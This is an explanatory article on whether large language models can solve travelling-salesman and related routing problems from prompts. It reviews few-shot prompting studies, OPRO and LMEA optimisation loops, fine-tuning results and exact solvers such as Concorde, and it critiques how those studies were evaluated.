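# Can large language models solve combinatorial optimisation problems from a prompt?

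## What would it mean for a language model to solve a combinatorial problem?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. People use it by writing a prompt in ordinary language and reading the continuation. Solving a combinatorial optimisation problem means finding the best of a finite but usually huge set of discrete arrangements, such as the order in which a van should visit its addresses or the assignment of jobs to machines. Mathematicians have built specialised algorithms for such problems since the 1950s. Can a general language model, given only a description of the problem and perhaps a few solved examples, find good arrangements by its own reasoning?

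The question grew out of two findings about prompting. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave it tasks purely as text. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contained solved examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case. In the zero-shot setting, it contained only an instruction. The weights stayed fixed in both. Until then, researchers had usually retrained a model on thousands of examples for each task, so it was a considerable change for a single fixed model to translate, answer questions and do three-digit sums. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether such a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The same doubt applies to any problem that textbooks have explained for decades, including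 the travelling salesman problem.

Two years later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed how much a zero-shot result could depend on wording. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its working, and then prompted it again to extract the answer. The accuracy of a successor to GPT-3 rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on the harder GSM8K. Eight worked examples in the prompt gave higher scores still (93.0 and 48.7 per cent), and the added sentence brought no gain on commonsense questions. Those scores are now out of date, but today's reasoning models still use the idea that a model may do better if it writes out its working first. Developers train them to produce a long chain of working before they answer.

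A model that can do many tasks from a prompt might also be able to solve optimisation problems. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* by describing such problems in words and asking models for solutions. A routing problem is harder than a school sum, which has one right answer and a known procedure for finding it. There are an enormous number of valid routes, some better than others, and nobody knows a quick procedure that always finds the best.

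### The problems and how to score an answer

*Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses a combinatorial optimisation problem as minimising f(x) over vectors x of whole numbers, subject to constraints of the form g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0. Here x encodes an arrangement and f(x) is its score (lower is better). An instance is one case of the problem with its numbers filled in, and its size n is usually the number of places or items.

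A solution is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, whatever its quality. For a feasible solution the usual score is the optimality gap:

gap = (cost found − best cost) / best cost

A gap of zero means that the solution is optimal.

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip that visits every given place once. Johnson and McGeoch (1995), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, state it as a search for an ordering π of n cities that minimises

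d(π(1), π(2)) + d(π(2), π(3)) + … + d(π(n), π(1)),

where d is the distance between two cities. In the symmetric version, the one at issue here unless the text says otherwise, the distance is the same in both directions.

The vehicle routing problem (VRP) extends the TSP to several vehicles, often with load limits (the capacitated form, CVRP) or a time window for each delivery. The solver has to decide which vehicle serves which customer as well as the order of the stops. The TSP is the special case with one vehicle and no load or time limits.

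### Four towns on a road

Take four towns on a straight road, at positions 0, 1, −2 and 6, and a salesman who lives at 0. A round trip and its reverse have the same length, so there are only three trips to compare:

| Round trip | Legs | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 6 → −2 → 0 | 1 + 5 + 8 + 2 | 16 |
| 0 → −2 → 1 → 6 → 0 | 2 + 3 + 5 + 6 | 16 |
| 0 → 1 → −2 → 6 → 0 | 1 + 3 + 8 + 6 | 18 |

No trip can be shorter than 16, because the salesman has to cover the eight units between −2 and 6 once in each direction. The first two trips are therefore both optimal.

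The most natural rule of thumb is to always go to the nearest unvisited town. Starting from 0, the route goes to 1, then −2 (three units away, while 6 is five away), then 6, then home. This is the only one of the three possible trips that isn't optimal, with a gap of (18 − 16) / 16, or 12.5 per cent. A random guess would be optimal two times in three, so a correct answer on an instance this small is weak evidence of any ability. Chance-level scores are a concern with real test sets too.

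A solution's feasibility has to be checked before its gap from the optimum is measured. The trip 0 → 1 → 6 → 0 has length 12, well below the optimum, but it is useless because it leaves out a town. Load limits make infeasible plans harder to spot. Suppose that each of the three outlying towns needs one parcel and the van holds two. The single trip of length 16 now breaks the limit. The best feasible plan is one trip to 1 and 6 (length 12) and another to −2 (length 4), for a total of 16. Every other way of dividing the parcels gives a total length of 18.

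The four-town case yields to inspection, but the number of distinct round trips is (n − 1)!/2, where the exclamation mark stands for the product of all whole numbers up to that point. It grows very fast:

| Places n | Distinct round trips | Time to check all, at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | negligible |
| 10 | 181,440 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 15 | 43,589,145,600 | about 44 seconds |
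| 20 | about 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | nearly two years |

Checking every possible trip through 33 cities would take trillions of years on the fastest supercomputer of 2009, which could perform 1,457 trillion operations a second, even if each trip took only one operation (Cook 2017, *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*). No competent solver works this way, but journalists often conclude from such figures that the problem is hopeless. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities, which is about right for checking every trip in turn.

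### Rules of thumb

A heuristic is a fast procedure that usually finds a good solution but doesn't guarantee the best one. Researchers often compare language models against three heuristics, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Some Important Heuristics for the TSP* sets out the steps of each.

The nearest neighbour rule from the four-town example starts at any town, repeatedly goes to the closest unvisited town, and returns home at the end. The early legs are short, but because the rule ignores the way back, the last few often cross the map to reach towns that the salesman passed by.

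Farthest insertion grows a closed loop instead of a path. It starts with a loop of one or two towns. At each step it picks the town outside the loop that is farthest from its nearest town on the loop, and inserts that town, k, between the neighbours i and j for which the detour d(i, k) + d(k, j) − d(i, j) is smallest. In the example, starting from 0, it first adds 6, which gives a loop of length 12. Adding −2 lengthens the loop by 4, and adding 1, which lies on the way, leaves the length at 16, which is optimal. Yang and colleagues used a variant under the same name that picks the town whose smallest detour is largest, so results for "farthest insertion" in different papers may come from different procedures.

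The third method, 2-opt, improves a finished trip. It removes two legs, which leaves two separate paths, and joins the paths in the only other way possible. It keeps the new trip if it is shorter, and repeats this until no exchange helps. In the nearest-neighbour trip above, replacing the legs 0–1 and −2–6 (total length 9) with 0–(−2) and 1–6 (total length 7) shortens the trip from 18 to 16. The result is only a local optimum, since reaching a shorter trip may require changing more than two legs at once.

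Johnson and McGeoch compared these heuristics on random instances of 100 or more cities. They measured how far each trip's length exceeded the Held–Karp bound, a computable lower limit on the length of any trip. For random points in the plane, that bound is about 0.7 per cent below the optimum, so the figures that follow slightly overstate the heuristics' distance from the optimum.

| Instances | Heuristic | 100 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
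|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points in the plane | Nearest neighbour | 25.6% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
| Random points in the plane | 2-opt | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Random distances | Nearest neighbour | 130% | 240% | 360% |
| Random distances | 2-opt | 34% | 70% | 125% |

In the lower half of the table, each distance is an independent random number, so a detour through a third city can be shorter than the direct route. The heuristics are much less useful there. A language model that does well on points on a map may be benefiting from the same geometry that helps the heuristics, so a good result on coordinates is weak evidence of how it would do with arbitrary distances.

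Simple rules also do better on small instances. Yang and colleagues tested two of them on five random maps at each size. Nearest neighbour had an average gap of 13.0 per cent at 10 cities and 19.7 per cent at 50, while their version of farthest insertion had average gaps of 3.2 and 9.8 per cent. A model with a gap of 10 per cent on a ten-city map has therefore done worse than the average for farthest insertion, which takes only a few lines of code.

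### What exact solvers achieve

An exact solver has to find a short trip and prove that no shorter one exists. The standard program for the TSP is Concorde, and University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains how it works. Each link between two places gets a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the trip uses the link and 0 means that it does not. Fractions are allowed at first. One rule is that the values of the links at each place must add up to two, for one arrival and one departure. Linear programming, a fast method for minimising a total under rules of this kind, then finds the values that give the smallest total length when each link's length is multiplied by its value. Every real trip also obeys the rules, so no trip can be shorter than this total, which makes it a lower bound.

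The first assignment is seldom a trip, since it may contain fractions or separate loops. Concorde then adds a rule that every trip satisfies but the current assignment violates, and solves again. For example, the values on the links leaving any group of places must add up to at least two, which rules out separate loops. Each added rule, called a cutting plane, tends to raise the bound. When progress stalls, the program picks a link, splits the remaining trips into those that use it and those that don't, and repeats the process on each group. Once the bound equals the length of a trip already found, that trip is optimal.

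University of Waterloo's *Concorde TSP Solver* reports that Concorde has used this method to find optimal solutions to all 110 instances of TSPLIB, the standard collection of test problems. The largest has 85,900 cities. Solution times for smaller problems are more useful for a comparison with language models. University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer found an optimal walk over 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds and one past 2,141 bars in 66.75 seconds. William Cook, one of Concorde's developers, says in a talk abstract from the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group that a phone can handle "in a snap" the 22 cities that supposedly need a thousand years.

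For very large instances, proving that a trip is the shortest can take far longer than finding it. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the table of walking times between 81,998 South Korean bars. Within an hour his heuristic program LKH had found a trip of 15,399,990 seconds, and by the next day it had one of 15,386,177 seconds, about 0.09 per cent shorter. Cook's team took until March 2025 to prove that no trip is shorter, using roughly 44 years of processor time spread over many machines. Mathematicians say they have solved an instance when they have such a proof, whereas studies of language models nearly always mean something closer to finding a good solution.

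### What NP-hardness rules out

The TSP is NP-hard, and people sometimes cite this as a reason why a language model could not solve it. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can decide. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes". "Is there a round trip shorter than 100 kilometres?" belongs to NP because you can quickly check a proposed trip by adding up its legs. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

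Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. If they do differ, then every algorithm that always finds the optimal trip has a worst-case running time that outgrows every polynomial. This applies to the worst instances as the number of cities, n, grows without limit, and doesn't rule out solving every instance of a given size. Dynamic programming, a method from the 1960s that builds the best trip from the best partial trips, needs on the order of n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, that is about 420 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

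NP-hardness also doesn't rule out good approximations. When the direct route between two cities is never longer than a detour, as on any map, Christofides' algorithm guarantees a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. For points in the plane, polynomial-time methods can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum, though they are slow in practice. Cook's abstract mentions a route through 136,606,128 stars that is provably at most 1.00018 times as long as the shortest. But Johnson and McGeoch cite a theorem that, for arbitrary distances, no polynomial-time heuristic can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum unless P = NP.

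A fixed model that writes an answer of moderate length does a polynomial amount of computing, so if P and NP differ, it cannot find the best solution to every instance of every size. This limit is modest, because it applies to every fast program and does not rule out solving small instances. Whether a given model finds the best round trip through 15 towns has to be tested by experiment.

### Three things that "solve" can mean

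The experiments differ in what does the searching. In direct answering, the model receives the instance and writes the solution itself, without code or an external solver. It has to work out or estimate the distances, compare alternatives and keep track of the towns it has already used, all in text. A reasoning model may try and discard many trips in its working before it answers. This still counts as direct answering because nothing outside the model scores the attempts.

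In iterated proposing, the model suggests solutions, an outside program scores them, and the scores go into the next prompt. Yang and colleagues built the best-known system of this kind, OPRO. The program does the arithmetic and keeps the best attempt, which alone can improve results considerably. In the four-town example, a single random guess is optimal with probability 2/3. If a program draws three random trips and keeps the shortest, the probability rises to 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96 per cent, without a language model. The model therefore deserves credit only for doing better than random proposals would with the same number of attempts.

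On the code route, the model writes a program, or a formal statement of the problem for a solver, and the computer does the search. A short loop over all 181,440 possible trips solves any ten-city instance exactly, and a correct call to Concorde solves one with a thousand cities. Such a result shows that the model understood the description and could formalise it, but does not show whether it could have found the shortest trip unaided. Conversely, a model that loses track of the cities when it writes out a long trip by hand may still write a correct program.

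Evidence for one of these abilities is therefore not evidence for another, and the literature does not always separate them. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with the OPRO paper, divides the field into direct, tool-augmented and tool-creating optimisation. The last two are forms of the code route, but the "direct" category includes iterated proposing. The survey puts the limit of direct optimisation at about 20 variables, citing the OPRO experiments with GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Those experiments ran models from 2023 in a loop with an outside scorer, so they do not measure what a reasoning model of 2026 can do in a single answer.

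## Do solved examples in the prompt help?

Masoud, Abdelhay and Elhenawy (2024), in *Exploring Combinatorial Problem Solving with Large Language Models*, ran an early test of direct answering on the TSP. They hoped to plan drone journeys and wanted to know whether non-experts could get good routes from an off-the-shelf model. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already weaker than GPT-4 and is now several generations old. Its scores are out of date, but the study still shows how easily a comparison of prompts can go wrong.

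The researchers generated 30 random instances at each of 14 sizes (10 to 22 places, and 27) and tried four prompts. The zero-shot prompt described the task, gave a formula for distance and asked for a table of all the distances, the best visiting order and its length. A second version added step-by-step instructions: work out every distance, compare all the possible orders, then add up the legs of the best one. Even ten places give 181,440 trips to compare, so no model could follow those instructions in a written answer of ordinary length. The two few-shot prompts put five solved examples of ten places each before the new instance, one with the step-by-step instructions and one, according to the paper, without them.

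| Median gap | 10 places | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44% | 54% | 69% | 79% | 132% | 100% |
| Zero-shot, step by step | 80% | 57% | 48% | 78% | 159% | 85% |
| Few-shot | 18% | 22% | 37% | 47% | 159% | 157% |
| Few-shot, step by step | 12% | 58% | 35% | 101% | 91% | 110% |

Plain few-shot prompting had a lower median gap than plain zero-shot at eight of the nine sizes from 10 to 18 places, and a higher one at 19, 20 and 21. There are no few-shot results for 22 and 27 places because the text exceeded the model's length limit. The required answer format added to the length, since the model had to write out the distance table before the route, and that table has 484 entries for 22 places.

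These medians are unreliable. They cover only valid trips, so each prompt may have been scored on a different subset of the 30 instances. The results also varied widely, with the middle half of the few-shot gaps spanning 157 percentage points for trips with ten places. The two medians of 159 per cent for trips with 20 places match to six decimals, which may be a copying error.

### What the five examples contained

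Masoud and colleagues use few-shot prompts to ask the model for a distance table, a visiting order and a total length. In the printed prompts, however, each of the five examples stops after the distance table, with no route or length. If they sent the prompts as printed, the model received five demonstrations of how to calculate distances, a useful first step, but no solved TSP instance. They may have shortened the examples for publication, but it would be odd to keep 500 distances and cut five short routes.

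The plain few-shot prompt, as printed, also contains the step-by-step instructions, so it is identical to the other few-shot prompt. If the prompts were run as printed, the differences between the last two rows of the table are due to chance. These differences are large: 22 against 58 per cent at 12 places, 47 against 101 at 17, and 159 against 91 at 20. Most of the differences between zero-shot and few-shot prompting are no larger.

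Two further details make any gain hard to attribute to the examples. The few-shot prompts required a strict machine-readable format, while the zero-shot prompts allowed a looser layout. The distance formula printed in all four prompts is also wrong. It subtracts Y1 from itself, so taken literally it leaves out all north–south distance. The tables in the examples use the correct distances, so the examples could have helped just by correcting this error.

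### Were the routes better than random?

Masoud and colleagues also gave each route a randomness score. A program shuffles the places many times and measures each shuffled trip. Then

randomness score = (random trips no longer than the model's trip) / (all random trips tried).

A low score is good. The paper treats it as a p-value, the probability that a random order would do at least as well, and concludes that a route is not random if the score is below 0.05. On the four-town road from the previous section, even an optimal route scores about 0.67, because two of the three possible routes are optimal. With ten scattered places, hardly any random orders come close to the optimum, so a good route should score near zero.

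Of the 52 median scores across the four prompts and various problem sizes, 50 are above 0.05, so by the authors' test a typical answer could have been a random ordering. At ten places, the median was 0.43 for zero-shot and 0.17 for few-shot prompting.

Taken together, the few-shot answers at small sizes were still probably better than random. Random answers would have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a median near 0.5, so a median of 0.17 over 30 valid trips would be very unlikely by chance. At 20 places, the few-shot median was 0.45, and there is little sign that the answers were better than random.

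Masoud and colleagues conclude that language models are "capable of effectively solving TSP instances", with or without examples. Their prompted results do not support this. Few-shot prompting left a gap of 18 per cent at ten places, which is worse than the nearest neighbour rule's average of 13.0 per cent on Yang and colleagues' ten-city maps. The few-shot gap also grows quickly as places are added.

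### Training on 400 solved trips

Masoud and colleagues got much better results when they fine-tuned the same model, adjusting its weights on examples instead of putting them in the prompt. They took the first ten points from each of 400 problem files and trained the model to write the distance table, the route and its length. The training example shown in the paper does include a route. They tested the fine-tuned model on the same random instances as before.

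They also asked the fine-tuned model for eleven answers per instance, with some randomness in its choice of words. A program discarded the invalid trips and kept the shortest of the rest. Keeping the best of several answers improves even random guesses, as in the example of the four-town road.

| Median gap, fine-tuned model | 10 places | 15 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.8% | 5.2% | 31.8% | 50.1% |
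| Best of three | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Best of eleven | 0.6% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 12.4% |

When the model gave a single answer, it was close to optimal at the size it had trained on and still did well at 15 places. At 22 places, its typical trip was 50 per cent longer than the best one. The median randomness scores stayed below 0.006 at every size, which the authors take as evidence of real problem solving. But this test gets easier as instances grow, because random trips get worse. At 22 places, a trip can be 50 per cent too long and still beat almost every random one.

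Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the experiment cannot show that training works better than prompting with the same material. The fine-tuned model had 400 examples, while the prompt had five, and the fine-tuning examples contained routes. The best of eleven was also tried only with the fine-tuned model.

### Showing the model a picture

In *Eyeballing Combinatorial Problems*, Elhenawy, Abdelhay and colleagues (2024) tested prompts whose examples did contain optimal routes. They gave Google's Gemini models an image of numbered points and asked them to find a round trip by visual inspection alone. People can often sketch a good tour this way. The test used 30 instances each of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points.

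They compared a zero-shot prompt with two few-shot prompts, each containing three solved examples. One showed the optimal routes as drawings, and the other listed them as point numbers. Neither few-shot prompt consistently reduced the median gap, which grew with problem size under all three prompts. They had expected the examples to help, and suggest that the number, order and variety of examples may need tuning. The wording also differed between the zero-shot and few-shot prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples either.

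Three examples of valid tours were not enough to make the model produce valid tours reliably. Some answers contained the wrong point numbers, and others left points out. Both kinds of error generally became more common as the pictures contained more points. The increase was in wrong numbers when solutions were shown as drawings, and in incomplete routes when they were shown as text.

Keeping the best of several answers did help, and the median gap fell as the number of answers rose, up to 13. In another test, the model was shown a drawing of its route and asked for a better route, ten times in a row. A program then kept the shortest route in the series, so part of any improvement came from that selection.

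A follow-up study, *Visual Reasoning and Multi-Agent Approach in Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)* (Elhenawy, Abutahoun and colleagues, 2024), developed this last idea and dropped the solved examples. It assigned three roles to OpenAI's GPT-4o. An "initializer" proposed a route from the picture. A "critic" looked at a drawing of that route and suggested seven alternatives. A "scorer" ranked the drawings by appearance, without measuring distances, and the top-ranked one went back to the critic. A simpler version had no scorer, and the critic suggested one alternative per round. The tests used one to three salesmen and 10 to 35 points.

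Both versions usually improved on the model's first route. For one salesman and ten points, a statistical test on 27 instances put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.001. But the comparison excluded every instance in which the first route was incomplete. With 35 points, that left only nine instances, too few to show a difference. More rounds did not reliably improve the route further. In one example from the simpler version, the route shrank from 24.24 to 22.86 units in the first round but later reached 24.73.

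The reported gaps should also be read with care, because the reference solutions came from a heuristic in Google's OR-Tools software and were not always optimal. For two and three salesmen, some average gaps at small sizes were negative. On instances this small, that probably reflects how the authors set up the reference more than GPT-4o's skill.

### What a demonstration can convey

A study of what models take from examples in general may help explain why optimal routes in the prompt make so little difference. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on 26 sets of questions with a fixed choice of answers, such as whether a review is positive or negative. By default the prompt contained 16 examples. They then replaced the correct answers in those examples with random ones.

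Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did much better than with no examples at all. Other changes lowered accuracy more. It often fell by 3 to 16 points when the example questions came from unrelated text. With the usual way of prompting, it fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the possible answers. Removing the pairing of question and answer eliminated most or all of the benefit. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to lay them out. The ability to match answers to questions comes mostly from earlier training.

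They restrict the claim to classification and multiple choice, and note that artificial tasks may depend more on correct examples. Knowing what form the answer takes also narrows the choices less for a route than for a classification. A model that knows a review must be positive or negative has two answers to choose from, while one that knows what a valid trip through ten places looks like still has 181,440.

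On the four-town road, copying the order of towns from a solved example can give a worse trip. Suppose the example puts towns A, B, C and D at positions 0, 1, −2 and 6 and gives the optimal trip A → B → D → C → A, of length 16. The new instance has the same four positions but different labels, with A at 0, B at 6, C at 1 and D at −2. Copying the order from the example gives 0 → 6 → −2 → 1 → 0, which has length 18 and is the only one of the three distinct round trips that isn't optimal.

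The demonstration usefully shows the format and rules of a valid answer, which is a list of letters where each town appears once and the trip ends where it began. An attentive reader might also notice that the salesman doubles back no more than he must, and might see on a map that good tours don't cross themselves. But the best order for the new towns depends on the distances between them. The model has to find that order by comparing alternatives, and a finished route doesn't show how the route was found.

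Examples can convey more when the task has a short, reliable procedure. *NPHardEval* (2023), which introduced a set of test problems graded by difficulty, put five examples before each question and varied how hard the examples were. The reasoning was that a model that had learned the method should benefit from both easy and hard examples, while one that was imitating would need examples like the question. The experiment covered two tasks with fast exact algorithms: searching a sorted list, and finding the edit distance between two strings (the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other). It did not cover the TSP.

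On edit distance, examples of the same difficulty as the question raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 0.318 to 0.564, with harder questions weighted more heavily. All its answers were readable with and without examples, so the gain did not come just from better formatting. GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, fell slightly from 0.536 to 0.518. In the list search, Claude 2 rose from 0.445 to 0.671, but its share of unreadable answers fell from 26 to 6 per cent, which accounts for at least part of the gain. Poorly matched examples could also lower accuracy. Yi-34b, an open model, fell from 0.620 to 0.065 when the examples were five levels easier than the question, and 94 per cent of its answers became unreadable.

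### Examples and newer models

Later work suggests that examples matter less as models improve. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested several families of open models on school and competition mathematics, with worked solutions as examples. Zero-shot prompting was as good or better for nearly all the stronger models once a scoring error was corrected. The scoring program had made the examples look more helpful on the school problems than they were, because it took the last number in each answer as the result, while zero-shot answers often put the result in a marked box elsewhere. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from examples. For the strong Qwen2.5 models, replacing half the words of the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that these models mostly ignored the examples.

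Reasoning models can do worse with examples than without. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models, with up to 32 billion weights, detailed solutions to the problems most similar to the one being solved, chosen from a collection of 114,000. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by as much as 35 per cent. The drops were smaller on a set of hard science questions.

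Wang and colleagues found two reasons a solved example can fail to help. Sometimes the model treated the new problem as the old one and copied steps that no longer applied. At other times it failed to carry over a method that would have worked. They got better results by having the model compare the two problems, write down what was useful and then solve the new one with the example removed. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 48 per cent on AIME with this procedure and 34 per cent when answering directly. Copying could be a greater danger in routing, because two lists of coordinates look much more alike than two competition problems, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

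*HeuriGym* (2025) is the closest recent test on combinatorial problems, and it uses the code route. The model writes a program, which runs on a few sample instances, and the results go into the next prompt. The demonstrations are these sample instances, not solved routes. The score combines the share of instances with a feasible solution and the quality of those solutions, and a score of 1 matches an expert's program. On a delivery problem with time windows, with ten rounds of revision, Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.24 with no samples, 0.28 with three and 0.42 with five. With five samples but only one round of revision, it scored 0.235, about the same as with no samples and ten rounds. The samples seem to have helped because the model could use the results to revise its program repeatedly.

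## Can a model improve a solution when it is shown past attempts and their scores?

Yang and colleagues apply a loop called OPRO ("optimization by prompting") to the TSP. It gives the model a different kind of example, namely earlier answers to the same instance, each with its score.

1. A program draws five random round trips and measures them.
2. It writes a prompt with the coordinates of the towns, earlier trips and their lengths (best last), and a request for a new trip that beats them all.
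3. The model answers this prompt up to eight times. A setting called the temperature adds randomness to its choice of words, so the answers differ.
4. The program measures the new trips and adds them to the list.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the trips stop getting shorter or a fixed number of rounds is over.

The prompt doesn't explain how to shorten a trip. The model is meant to notice what the better trips have in common and build on it. The order in which the attempts are listed may also matter. Yang and colleagues developed the loop mainly to search for instructions, such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", that raise a model's accuracy on school mathematics and similar questions. In that work, listing the best attempts last worked better than listing them first or randomly, perhaps because the end of a prompt has more influence on the answer.

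### Scores without a formula

In the routing test, the prompt contains both the map and the scored list, so a good trip could come from either. Another experiment by Yang and colleagues gave the model only past attempts and their scores. They generated 50 points scattered around a straight line y = wx + b and asked for the values of w and b that fit best. They left out the formula because a model can often work out the answer directly from it. The prompt listed the 20 best pairs (w, b) so far, each with a number showing how badly it fitted.

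The first five guesses for w and b lay between 10 and 20, a range that contains 121 pairs of whole numbers. When the true values were 15 and 14, GPT-4 reached the best pair after trying 17 different pairs on average. When they were 36 and −1, well outside the starting range, it needed about 116. GPT-4 was the best of three models at continuing a trend. For example, if the error fell as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three to try (8, 4) next.

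So GPT-4 could use scores to choose its next attempt. But fitting a line is an easy case, because the error changes smoothly and has a single minimum, so a step that helped once will usually help again. The length of a round trip changes less predictably. Moving a town one place earlier in the order may shorten the trip, but moving it another place earlier may make the trip longer than it was originally. Yang and colleagues list problems with many such ups and downs among those where the loop gets stuck.

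### How many trips did GPT-4 need?

The travelling salesman tests used five random maps at each size and compared the results with optimal routes from Gurobi, a commercial solver. The models, which include Google's text-bison, date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models perform.

| Average gap | 10 places | 15 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 13.0% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 19.7% |
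| Farthest insertion | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| OPRO with text-bison | 0.0% | 4.4% | 30.4% | 219.8% |
| OPRO with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 133.0% |
| OPRO with GPT-4 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| Maps GPT-4 solved optimally | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With ten places, GPT-4 found the best trip after 9.6 rounds on average. At eight trips a round, that is about 77 proposals, out of 181,440 possible trips. Adding the five starting trips makes 82, and 82 random trips would include the best one only about once in 2,200 attempts. GPT-4 found it on all five maps, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

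The weaker models also did better than chance on the large maps. For 50 random points in a square, the average random trip is about 4.6 times as long as the shortest, a gap of roughly 360 per cent. GPT-3.5's gap of 133 per cent is far smaller, though a route that long is still very bad.

A model that has the map in its prompt should easily beat random draws. Testing whether the past attempts helped would also require having GPT-4 write 77 trips without seeing any earlier ones, then keeping the shortest. The TSP results include no such run. Keeping the best of just eleven independent answers can cut the gap a great deal, as Masoud and colleagues found with their fine-tuned model.

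The choice of comparison methods also favours the loop, because nearest neighbour and farthest insertion each build one trip and stop, while GPT-4 had dozens or hundreds of attempts, with a program measuring every one. A fairer comparison would be with 2-opt, given the same number of measurements. A trip through n places has n(n − 3)/2 possible exchanges of two legs, which is 35 for ten places and 1,175 for 50. With ten places, 77 measurements would let 2-opt check every exchange about twice, which may or may not be enough to reach the optimum from a random start, and GPT-4 could well win. A GPT-4 win looks less likely on larger maps, since 2-opt came within about 5 per cent of the lower bound on Johnson and McGeoch's maps of 100 cities and more, while GPT-4's gap at 50 places was 11 per cent. Yang and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they say they did not design OPRO to beat specialised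 solvers.

The average number of rounds is also easy to misread, because it includes only successful runs. At 20 places, the average of 195.5 rounds comes from the two maps that GPT-4 solved and excludes the three on which it never reached the optimum.

### Breeding trips

A few weeks after OPRO, *Large Language Models as Evolutionary Optimizers* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the model more specific instructions. Its method, LMEA, borrows from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of solutions and make new ones from the best. "Crossover" combines two solutions, often by copying the first part of one trip and adding the missing places in the order they appear in the other. For example, A-B-C-D-E-F and A-D-B-F-C-E produce A-B-C-D-F-E. "Mutation" then makes a small random change, such as swapping two places.

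Ordinary evolutionary algorithms carry out these operations in code. LMEA instead prompts the model to choose two parents from 16 trips, cross them, mutate the result and repeat until it has 16 new trips. A program measures the new trips, and the best 16 of the old and new trips form the next generation. If 20 generations pass without a new best trip, the program raises the model's temperature by 0.1 to make its proposals more varied. A full run has 250 generations, or up to 4,000 new trips.

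Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave OPRO the same number of trips. At each size, they tested five maps with places spread evenly and five with places in clusters.

| Average gap | 10 places | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMEA, even spread | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| OPRO, even spread | 0.0% | 5.2% | 26.3% | 53.6% |
| Farthest insertion, even spread | 2.2% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
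| LMEA, clusters | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| OPRO, clusters | 0.0% | 8.1% | 19.8% | 48.3% |
| Farthest insertion, clusters | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

LMEA found the optimum on 18 of the 20 maps with 10 or 15 places, according to the paper's detailed results, although its text reports 19. A map with 15 places has over 43 billion possible trips, so 4,000 random draws would almost never include the best one. Farthest insertion did better on maps with 20 or more places. It also takes a fraction of a second, while a full LMEA run took about half a day.

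Liu and colleagues take LMEA's lead over OPRO as evidence that crossover and mutation work when a language model performs them. The comparison is suggestive, but the temperature rule, which is part of the surrounding program, also mattered a lot. Without it, LMEA's gap on the evenly spread maps of 20 places rose from 3.9 to 11.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues also did not report checking whether the model crossed its chosen parents or wrote some other plausible trip.

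The OPRO results also differ between the two papers. With GPT-3.5 on maps of 20 places, Yang and colleagues report a gap of 4.4 per cent, while Liu and colleagues report 26.3 per cent. The maps were different, and the exact prompts and model versions may have been too. With five maps per size, the result can also change a good deal when another group repeats the test.

### Feedback from the model itself

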